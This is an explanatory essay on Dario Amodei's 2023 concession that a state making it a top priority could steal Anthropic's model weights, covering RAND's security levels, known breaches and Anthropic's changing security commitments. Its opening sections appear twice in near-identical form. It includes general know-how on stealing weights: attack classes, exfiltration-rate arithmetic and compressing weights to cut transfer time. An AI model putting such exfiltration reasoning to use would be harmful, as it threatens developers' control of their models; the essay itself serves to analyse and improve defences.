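# Dario Amodei's 2023 warning that a determined state could steal Anthropic's model weights

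## What Amodei said, and which lab he meant

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In an interview published on 8 August 2023, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Anthropic's security at the time could keep "a dedicated state level actor" from getting the weights of Claude 2, then the company's newest model. Amodei answered that it depended on how dedicated the actor was. He added about a minute later that if stealing Anthropic's model weights were a state's top priority, the company could not resist and the state "would succeed."

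People who retell this answer tend to exaggerate it, either by applying it to most AI labs or by adding that foreign governments were already trying to break in. Amodei said neither in that interview. He did say something like the claim about foreign governments in 2025, but about a different kind of theft. Other people have made the claim about most labs.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished AI model. A company stores them as files, which anyone who gets far enough into its systems can copy. In *Lock down the labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness calling for much tighter security at AI companies, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". That file is expensive to produce. When Patel suggested that models like Claude 2 had cost something like $100 million, Amodei replied that the order of magnitude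 was "not wrong".

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Amodei calls some of them "compute multipliers", because knowing one benefits a company in the same way as owning more computing power. He told Patel that some of these secrets are "like a one line equation", which an employee could leak from memory, unlike a model's weights.

A state actor is a government's intelligence or hacking service, or a group working for one. No state puts its full effort into every target, because attacks have diplomatic consequences, as Amodei pointed out, and use up scarce resources. "Top priority" is therefore an important qualifier in his concession, which was about one of the few operations to which a highly capable state gives its greatest effort.

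### The two passages

Anthropic had about 150 employees in the summer of 2023. Amodei had testified to the US Senate in late July, about two weeks before the interview appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still cites that testimony as an example of the company's push for regulation. He was also warning in 2023 that AI models might be able to help with biological weapons within two or three years. He told Patel that the United States was "substantially ahead" of China, but that ChatGPT's success had spurred Chinese companies to try hard to catch up.

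Patel raised the subject of security about 43 minutes in, first asking how Anthropic had kept its technical designs from leaking when its competitors had been "less successful". Amodei said he "can't comment on anyone else's security" and didn't know what was going on inside other companies. He said Anthropic tells people about a given compute multiplier only if they need to know about it, so very few employees could leak all of the secrets, though a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Anthropic had introduced these measures only in the previous few months. Amodei thought they made a leak harder, but he did not claim that they ruled one out. He urged other companies to copy them.

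All of that protects secrets, but it does much less for weights, since a thief who copies the finished file doesn't need to know how anyone made it. Patel asked about the file next, and Amodei's answer became famous. Between saying "it depends" and "no", Amodei mentioned a goal of making an attack cost more than training a model from scratch, which Anthropic had not yet reached. He said the company's security was at "a very high standard" for its size, and that there was "just no comparison" with most 150-person companies. But he then conceded that a state could steal the weights if it made doing so a top priority. Patel had asked about a dedicated state, while Amodei himself chose the words "top priority" and "our model weights".

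Patel then asked how long this would stay true as the models became more valuable. He also asked how much of the know-how could be written down, and Amodei answered only that second question. He advised limiting the number of people who know something. He said he would guarantee that a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret has a leaker, and added, "I guarantee you have a spy."

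Half an hour later, when the conversation had moved to China, Patel asked whether a Chinese organisation that obtained Anthropic's blueprints or code could set up a lab that competed with the leading American ones. Amodei was unsure that it could do so fast, but the possibility concerned him, and he gave it as one reason for Anthropic's heavy focus on cybersecurity. He mentioned a recent company post about a two-key system for access to the weights, and hinted at other measures he preferred not to describe. He then returned, unprompted, to the limits of Anthropic's security, saying that everything it was doing was "not sufficient yet for a super determined state level actor at all". He expected it to stop most attacks, including those by a less determined state. He said that much remained to be done, and that some of it might need new security research.

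This second answer is more informative than "They would succeed" because Amodei rates Anthropic's defences as strong enough against ordinary attackers and half-hearted states, but not against a determined state. He was describing one company's defences in mid-2023, and the word "yet" reflects his expectation that they would improve. He was not claiming that states can always steal weights.

Patel asked Amodei whether the place where very advanced AI is eventually built would look like Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Amodei recalled a running joke about a data centre next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker. When Patel later returned to the bunker, Amodei called it a metaphor and talked about existing data centres. He said some of the really expensive attacks involve going into the data centre and taking the data there, or intercepting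 it on its way to the company. He added that Anthropic had worked hard to keep its data centres in the United States, and that future ones would have to be "very secure" by design.

### What the interview does not contain

Amodei said plainly that Anthropic could not stop a state that made stealing its model weights a top priority. He said this twice, in different words, the second time without being asked.

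Amodei did not say that most AI labs were in the same position. He compared Anthropic's security favorably with that of other companies of about 150 people, but Google, one of its main competitors, was much larger. Nothing in the interview ranks Anthropic's security against Google's or OpenAI's, and Amodei turned down an invitation to rank them. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's vulnerability that those labs would fail too. If part of the remedy still needed research, though, perhaps no lab had it, and I think that argument has some force.

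## What Amodei said, and which lab he meant

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. In an interview released on 8 August 2023, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Anthropic's security at the time could keep "a dedicated state level actor" from getting the weights of Claude 2, then the company's newest model. Amodei answered that it depended on how dedicated the actor was. About a minute later, he himself raised the question of whether Anthropic could resist if stealing its model weights were a state's top priority. "No," he said. "They would succeed."

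People who retell this answer tend to turn it into a judgment on most AI labs, or a report that foreign governments were already trying to break in. Amodei said neither in that interview. Other people have made the first claim themselves, and Amodei said something like the second in 2025, but about a different kind of theft.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished AI model. A company stores them as files, which anyone who gets far enough into its systems can copy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, calls for much tighter security at AI companies and describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". When Patel suggested that models like Claude 2 had cost something like $100 million to produce, Amodei replied that the order of magnitude was "not wrong".

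Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Amodei calls some of them "compute multipliers", because knowing one gives a company the same benefit as owning more computing power. Some of them, he told Patel, are "like a one line equation", which an employee could memorize and take out of the building, unlike a model's weights.

A state actor is a government's intelligence or hacking service, or a group working for one. No state puts its full effort into every target, because attacks do diplomatic damage, as Amodei pointed out, and use up resources that are scarce even for a government. So "top priority" is an important qualification in what he conceded, since he was describing one of the few operations to which a highly capable state gives its greatest effort.

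### The two passages

Anthropic had about 150 employees in the summer of 2023. Amodei had testified to the US Senate in late July, about two weeks before the interview appeared. Amodei (2026) cited that testimony in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as an example of the company's push for regulation. In 2023 he also warned that AI models might be able to help with biological weapons within two or three years. He told Patel that the United States was "substantially ahead" of China, but that the release of ChatGPT had been a starting gun and the Chinese were now trying hard to catch up.

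Patel opened the subject of security about 43 minutes in by asking how Anthropic had kept its technical designs from leaking when its competitors had been "less successful." Amodei said, "Can't comment on anyone else's security," and added that he didn't know what was going on inside other companies. He said Anthropic tells people about a given compute multiplier only if they need to know about it, so that very few employees could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. He likened this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. Anthropic had introduced these measures only in the previous few months. He thought they made a leak harder but didn't claim they ruled one out, and he urged other companies to do the same.

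All of that protects secrets but does much less for weights, since a thief who copies the finished file doesn't need to know how it was made. Patel next asked about a dedicated state stealing the file, and Amodei's answer is the one people remember. He began with "it depends" and mentioned a goal of making an attack cost more than training a model from scratch, which Anthropic had not yet reached. He said its security was at "a very high standard" for its size, and that there was "just no comparison" with most 150-person companies. But he then said "no", Anthropic could not stop a state whose "top priority" was to steal "our model weights". Both of those phrases were Amodei's own, not Patel's.

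Patel then asked how long this would stay true as the models became more valuable. He also asked whether the know-how could fit in a blueprint, and Amodei answered only this second question. He advised limiting the number of people who know something. He said he would guarantee that a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret has a leaker, and added, "I guarantee you have a spy."

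Half an hour later, Patel asked whether the Chinese could set up a lab that competed with the leading American ones if they obtained Anthropic's blueprints or code. Amodei was unsure that they could do so quickly, but the possibility concerned him, and he gave it as one reason for Anthropic's heavy focus on cybersecurity. He mentioned a recent company post about a two-key system for access to the weights, and hinted at other measures that he preferred not to describe. He then said again, without being asked, that everything Anthropic was doing was "not sufficient yet for a super determined state level actor at all", though he expected it to stop most attacks and a less determined state. He said the company had a lot more to do, some of which might need new security research.

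This second answer is more informative than "They would succeed" because it distinguishes between attackers. Amodei thought Anthropic could stop ordinary attackers and half-hearted states, but not a determined state. He also said "yet", because he was describing one company's defences in mid-2023 and expected to improve them. That is much narrower than claiming that states can always steal weights.

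Patel asked Amodei whether the place where someone builds very advanced AI would look like Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Amodei recalled a running joke about a data centre next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker. When Patel later brought up the bunker again, Amodei called it a metaphor and talked about the data centres. He said some of the really expensive attacks involve going into the data centre to steal the data, or intercepting it on its way to the company. He added that Anthropic had worked hard to keep its data centre in the United States, and that future ones would have to be "very secure".

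### What the interview does not contain

Amodei plainly said that Anthropic could not hold off a top-priority theft by a state. He said it twice, in different words.

Amodei did not say that most AI labs were in the same position. He said Anthropic's security was unusually good compared with other companies of about 150 people. Google was not a company of that size, so his comparison doesn't show that its security was worse and would also fail. He also said that new research "may" be necessary for part of the remedy, which gives some reason to think that no lab had it yet. He did not rank Anthropic's security against Google's or OpenAI's in the interview, and he had declined an invitation to talk about competitors.

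Amodei also did not say that states were already trying to steal model weights. His closest remark, the one about the spy, concerned a hypothetical company several times Anthropic's size that keeps no secrets from its own staff. Late in the interview, Patel asked why ordinary tech companies seemed not to have been hacked. Amodei acknowledged that many attacks might go unnoticed, which is a point about how little the public sees, but he reported no attempt on Anthropic.

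### What he said later

Eighteen months later, Jordan Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a 5 February episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, and reminded him of having said that "if it's a state's top priority to steal weights, they will". The paraphrase is close, but it omits "our", which turns a judgement about Anthropic's defences in 2023 into a general rule. Amodei did not object and answered the broader question. He said that keeping state actors away from the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible. It would require help from the US government's counterintelligence services and from the models themselves, which he expected to become good at defending computer systems.

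Amodei's two answers are mostly consistent, because in 2023 he was talking about what Anthropic had and in 2025 about what a company might manage with a government's help. He told Schneider that Anthropic's current measures were "strong but relatively ordinary" for a tech company, and that protection against states belonged to levels of its safety policy that it had not reached. So his 2023 answer still held for Anthropic on its own. Schneider doubted the 2025 answer, because the government had failed to protect the emails of Gina Raimondo, until recently the commerce secretary, and the Chinese could listen in on American phone calls. But he too added a second question, about how useful stolen weights would be, and Amodei answered that one.

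Amodei went further on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Michael Froman, president of the American foreign-policy think tank, asked what Anthropic had proposed to the new administration. One item was help against industrial espionage, for which Amodei said China was well known. He said many algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and take up a few lines of code. He was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and said "they may be succeeding".

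Retellings read this later claim back into 2023, but it is about secrets, while the 2023 concession was about weights. Amodei described no incident. He had just named China as a country with a record of such theft, then spoke of "folks". He was also asking for government help at the time. He may well know more than he can say publicly, so none of this makes him wrong, but "I'm sure" and "may be" express a belief, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a report of a theft.

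Press accounts were already making the remark stronger than it was. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* described Amodei as explicitly naming China as a country that carries out such spying. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* stayed closer to what he said, calling AI firms "likely targets". By August, commentary had gone further. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites Amodei for the view that Chinese industrial espionage is a primary concern of leading labs, then adds its own claim that the threat is "an active siege".

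Patel interviewed Amodei a second time in 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei raised the possibility that a country with a strong enough model might gain "offensive cyber dominance" and be able to break into any computer system unless the other side had an equivalent defence. This complicates the hope he had expressed to Schneider, because using models to guard the weights would depend heavily on whose models are better. In July 2026, *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), a post denying that Anthropic wanted to ban models that anyone can download, quoted Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI". That claim is stronger than anything Amodei had said in 2023, but it is Vance's, and the quotation does not specify what the regimes took or from whom.

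### Others who make the same claim

Direct quotations of the 2023 remark seem to be rare, and Schneider's is the clearest. Much later writing makes the same claim independently. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies which can't secure their weights are "just building AGI for the CCP", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party would end up with their work towards human-level AI, and he thinks that on current trends even North Korea could steal the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that AI companies cannot protect their unreleased models alone, which is close to what Amodei was asking Washington for in 2025.

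The claim about most labs comes from a separate source, Jeffrey Ladish's February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His "informed guess" was that most labs stood between the second and third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND. Only the fifth should stop a leading state that badly wants the weights. Ladish also said he expected that state actors had already stolen weights or other crucial intellectual property from AI companies. He was speaking for himself, as head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, and he brought up Amodei for the prediction about biological weapons. People could easily remember the talk and Amodei's interview as a single warning from Anthropic, because Ladish had worked on the company's security team until 2022.

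## Whether a determined state could be kept out

Amodei's answer depended on how dedicated the state was, but he offered no way to measure that. The following year, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out a widely used scale. It groups attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation and describes the protection that would stop each group. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 people working at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The table condenses its attacker definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

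| Attacker category | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 |
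| Standard state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

The leading states can run a standard operation more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful of operations. RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

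RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine classes. Four are ordinary hacking: running hostile code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it, such as a forgotten copy of the file. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems; eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks; physical entry; tampering with suppliers; and recruiting or blackmailing staff. Defending against one class doesn't protect against the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

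RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." In the report's summary, it wrote more specifically that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. This supports Amodei's concession, because customers reached Claude 2 over the internet. RAND was describing what anyone could build, so any lab selling access to its best model faced the same problem.

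"They would succeed" is still a stronger claim than RAND's. A company without SL5 can't credibly promise to stop most top-priority operations, but some of those operations might fail anyway. The experts also disagreed most about this part of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND isn't a fully independent check on Amodei, since the experts it thanks include Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team.

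Amodei's "top priority" state easily fits RAND's highest category, although this is an interpretation because he spoke before the scale existed. Half an hour after his first answer, he added that he expected Anthropic's defences to stop a less determined state, which is much harder to place. He could have meant a state running a standard operation with 100 people, or one that had given the job to a hacking group as a low priority, which RAND would count as professional opportunism. If he meant a standard operation, he was claiming that a 150-person company had security close to SL4 in 2023.

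According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews that put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below it. Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems, which is a fair objection to a precise grade. But Faisal also describes an Anthropic risk report from August that treats state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws as outside what its safeguards cover, and says that no leading developer can stop them. So Amodei's 2023 warning looks sounder than the reassurance he gave with it.

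### Making theft dearer than training

Amodei himself measured security in dollars. He told Patel that Anthropic's head of security, who had previously worked on Google's Chrome browser, liked to ask how much a successful attack on the company would cost. The goal was for an attack to cost more than training a model, which was on the order of $100 million for Claude 2's generation.

Suppose Anthropic has met its goal and stealing the weights costs $150 million. For a state that values the model at $1 billion and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it, the attack would be worth $500 million on average, or $350 million after paying for it. If the state could instead train an equally good model for $100 million, it would come out $900 million ahead, so it should train its own.

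The goal therefore makes theft unattractive compared with training only for a state that can train a model itself. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A state that can't buy enough chips can't train a model for $100 million, even if an American company can, so it may reasonably pay more than the cost of training to steal one. Running the stolen model would take far less computing power than training it did.

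Amodei recognised that the goal was not to guarantee that a state would be kept out. He said "you need the talent as well", apparently meaning that a state with money but without skilled researchers might still prefer to steal. He also mentioned diplomatic damage and the drain on scarce hacking resources, both of which would discourage theft. A government could use a flaw that only it knows about in many operations, but it risks losing that flaw with each use. In the example, these two losses would have to be worth more than $350 million together to make the attack unprofitable. Better defences could do the same without any diplomacy, by reducing the chance of success to below 15%.

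It is also unclear what "cost" should include. RAND warns that the price of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to what a major state pays, because the state already has the tools, the staff and often the access, and reuses them. An attack that would cost a newcomer $150 million might cost an established intelligence service a small fraction of that.

On RAND's budgets, an attack costing a little over $100 million is ten times too expensive for a standard state operation but well within the $1 billion of a top-priority one. Anthropic could therefore have fully met its goal of making theft cost more than training, and "they would succeed" might still have been true. The goal also changes over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if chip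 prices stay the same, the computing needed to match a $100 million model costs about $12.5 million two years later. An old model becomes easy to protect by this standard because it is hardly worth stealing, but the standard gets harder to meet for the newest models. Patel was already asking about $10 billion training runs, and making theft cost more than one of those would mean raising its cost to over ten times the budget of RAND's top-priority operation.

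### The record of known thefts

Late in the interview Patel objected that many technology companies have valuable secrets and no known breach. Amodei cited a case from that summer, in which hackers had read the email of US officials, including Gina Raimondo, through Microsoft. The hackers, whom Microsoft and the US government linked to China, had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

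The Microsoft email breach is good evidence against the claim that large technology companies are safe. Microsoft had far more security staff than Anthropic had employees, yet the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. But a US government review board later concluded that the breach could have been prevented, so the case doesn't show that a state can beat a company that makes no serious mistakes. Email may also be easier to steal than model weights, because it has to be reachable from almost anywhere and mailboxes are small.

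RAND counts the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the equipment around them physically cannot send out more than one megabyte a second. A thief who has beaten every other defence would then need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying. At ten kilobytes a second, the same theft would take more than six years. But limits this low are hard to impose on a model that serves millions of customers, because it has to send out a great deal of text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for normal work.

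Operation Aurora, the campaign that Google disclosed in January 2010 and traced to China, is closer to the theft of a model because it targeted intellectual property at one of the strongest technology companies in the world. According to RAND, the attackers used targeted phishing (deceptive messages written for particular people) to get at trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies. The case is old, though, and Google rebuilt much of its security afterwards.

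The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, also discovered in 2010, showed that disconnecting a network from the internet is not enough by itself to protect it. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at a site whose control systems had no internet connection. Stealing model weights from an isolated network would be harder, because the attacker would have to get terabytes of data out rather than just get a destructive program in.

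RAND's other examples of breaches at well-defended targets include another at Microsoft, in 2022, when the criminal group Lapsus$ stole source code. If criminals can get that far into Microsoft, a state presumably can too. However, none of these cases involved an AI model, and a list of breaches includes only companies that lost something.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became known because copies appeared online, whereas a spy would want to keep a theft secret.

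No confirmed theft of weights by a state seems to have become public since Amodei's warning. The main official accusation of 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and does not require the weights. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and FBI had accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models.

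The absence of a confirmed theft is only a little reassuring, because successful spies keep quiet and victims often don't know. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 30%, and thinks four in five such thefts would stay hidden. Hearing of no confirmed case should lower their estimate to about 26%, or to about 18% if they think only half would stay hidden.

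The same reasoning does not support those who, like Ladish, expect that thefts have already happened. A lack of reported thefts is slightly more likely if none has occurred, and if secrecy can explain away any lack of evidence, the belief in thefts needs other evidence to support it. Amodei's claim also applied only to a state that made stealing the weights its top priority, and perhaps no state did so in 2023. Outsiders would have evidence against his claim only if they learned of a top-priority operation that failed, and neither the state nor Anthropic would have much reason to announce one.

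### What state-proof protection would take

If RAND was right that the necessary defences did not exist in 2024, the next question is whether anyone can build them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what those defences would involve, written for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit works with security staff from the leading labs and wants those labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only the measures that companies must start years in advance.

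The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights are kept in even more isolated enclaves, each in a single building, which run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if everything else fails, so larger transfers have to be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices. The buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals. Nobody enters the protected areas alone.

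Much of this is expensive but familiar to governments. The chips are a harder problem because they would have to protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the host computer or has physical possession of the chips. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features.

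Three uncertainties could disrupt the plan. Private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough without government powers. No one has a reliable way to find hostile material hidden in training data. Encryption may not be able to protect long-distance links between data centres against a state, and if it can't, training one model across several sites may become impractical. The doubt about encryption grew in December 2026, when the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports.

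The isolated network is meant for developing models and using them inside the company. The draft's main case is a lab close to automating its own research, whose best model is worth more used in-house than sold. Claude 2, by contrast, was sold to customers. RAND had already said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research, perhaps including a sealed hardware module that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed such a module among the things to design and build. A company might therefore be able to protect an unreleased model from a top-priority operation well before it can protect the one its customers use.

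Some of the necessary security measures also make no commercial sense for the company that would pay for them, according to Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts. They argue that states threaten AI labs on a scale no single company can handle, and they want governments to share classified intelligence and help fund the work. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. In Amodei's calculation, deterrence would make an attack less worthwhile because of its consequences, even if the labs' security stayed the same.

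Some of these authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Sella Nevo led the 2024 RAND report and is a senior author of the July agenda, and the SL5 draft thanks two people from Irregular. The sources agree that security able to keep out a determined state is missing, slow to build and probably beyond a company acting alone. Their agreement is informed, but because of these ties it should not count as several independent findings.

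## What Anthropic has promised about securing its models

Anthropic has promised to protect the models it sells from many attackers, but never from a determined state. Until February 2026, it also promised to protect future, more dangerous models against states before training or releasing them. Anthropic has changed the list of attackers it promises to stop several times since 2023, mostly by shortening it.

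### Two promises in July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies, including Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. One was to protect the weights of unreleased models by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The companies agreed to give access only to people whose jobs required it, and to guard the weights like their most valuable trade secrets. They named no particular attacker, so a company could keep this promise and still have its weights stolen by a state.

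Four days later, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the post about a two-key system that Amodei mentioned to Patel. The company called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. Under this rule, nobody has standing access. An engineer asks a colleague for access and gives a business reason, and the colleague grants it for a limited time.

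Two-party control stops a thief who has stolen one password or bribed one employee, because one person's access is no longer enough. It works less well if the second person approves plausible requests out of habit, and it doesn't help at all if the thief finds a flaw in the software that enforces it. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already used the method against "the most advanced threat actors", but did not claim that the method keeps them out.

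Anthropic also proposed that the government treat AI labs like banks and other critical infrastructure, so that agencies would share information about well-resourced attackers. It suggested making its recommended practices a condition of government contracts. Because most labs rent computers from cloud providers that sell to the government, this could change practices across the industry before any new law passed.

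### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to ensure that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them without spending heavily. This was close to the goal Amodei had described to Patel of making theft expensive, although Anthropic did not say how expensive.

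Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the commitment to make theft expensive for states. Anthropic also replaced its detailed list of security measures with a description of the intended result, and specified which attackers ASL-3 should protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without novel methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

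Anthropic made these exclusions because it expected an ASL-3 model to add little to the harm that such attackers can already do. ASL-3 is mainly meant to address the danger of a model helping people with an undergraduate science degree make biological or chemical weapons, and a major state has its own weapons scientists. This reasoning is good as far as the thief's own weapons programme is concerned, but a state could also pass the weights to someone else or use them to improve its own AI.

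Version 2.0 also removed a promise to protect less capable (ASL-2) models against distillation. Anthropic reasoned that those models were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4. The company had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

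The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for this. The company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But one thief is enough if the weights then go online, as Meta's did in 2023, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

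Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The timing makes it look as if the company weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it, although it may have noticed an unclear footnote while preparing for ASL-3. Either way, RAND includes insiders with real access among the attackers SL3 should stop, so ASL-3 now requires less than SL3 on this point.

### The controls behind the promise

When ASL-3 took effect on 22 May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had more than 100 security controls. They included two-party approval for access to the weights, stricter procedures for changing its systems, and a rule that staff computers run only approved software.

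Anthropic gave more detail in plans that it had published the previous October and called non-binding. To reach the weights, an employee would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware security device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Researchers would have tools that let them work without accessing the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights to expose intruders and search its premises for listening devices. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic estimated that meeting the ASL-3 standard would take 5–10% of its staff.

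In May 2025, Anthropic singled out one control, a limit on how fast data can leave the places where it stores model weights. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

The limit gives defenders more time to notice a theft, but it helps only if they do. A thief could also compress the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would make the model somewhat worse but cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to under five. And a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone with physical access to the machine from taking the data directly.

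### The cloud providers' staff

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy by running Claude on other companies' computers. He pointed out that copies of Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that weights can't be safer than the data centres that hold them. He argued that a team at one of those companies could get at the machines and extract the weights if a senior executive supported it. All three companies develop their own AI models, and Anthropic had explicitly promised protection against corporate espionage teams.

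Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply addresses the charge that Anthropic has looser rules for cloud providers, but Habryka mainly doubted whether any such rules could protect the models from the company that owns the data center.

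Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a more detailed answer. His impression was that the company was highly protected against the attackers it had promised to stop. He said these included any employees of a partner company who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details.

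That leaves out people at the partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka objected that the promise would mean little if the exception included those companies' top executives, who have the strongest motive. He wrote that, on that reading, Anthropic would not consider it a security incident if the head of Microsoft or of Google DeepMind downloaded Claude's weights to a personal computer. He was only inferring that such executives count as authorised. Karnofsky replied that parts of Habryka's argument misread him, but did not go through them all.

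The policy's wording partly supports each side. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's data centre, which suggests that the partner's staff matter. But it asked only for strong protection against "most attackers", and a conspiracy led by a cloud provider's executives would be an unusual attack. Habryka's technical premise is plausible, since Thiergart and colleagues later found that commercial AI chips are not designed to resist physical attack. He showed that there could be a gap. Neither reply explained how Anthropic closes it, and whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on controls that it keeps secret.

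In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They did not steal any weights, but for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned about the incident from an outside tip and shut the contractors out within 90 minutes. A limit that makes a theft take 18.5 days is much less useful if intruders can go unnoticed for weeks.

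### From requirement to recommendation

Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said this level of security would protect the weights against states, and it had committed not to train or release such a model without the required safeguards. But it had not defined ASL-4 and left the details to a future update.

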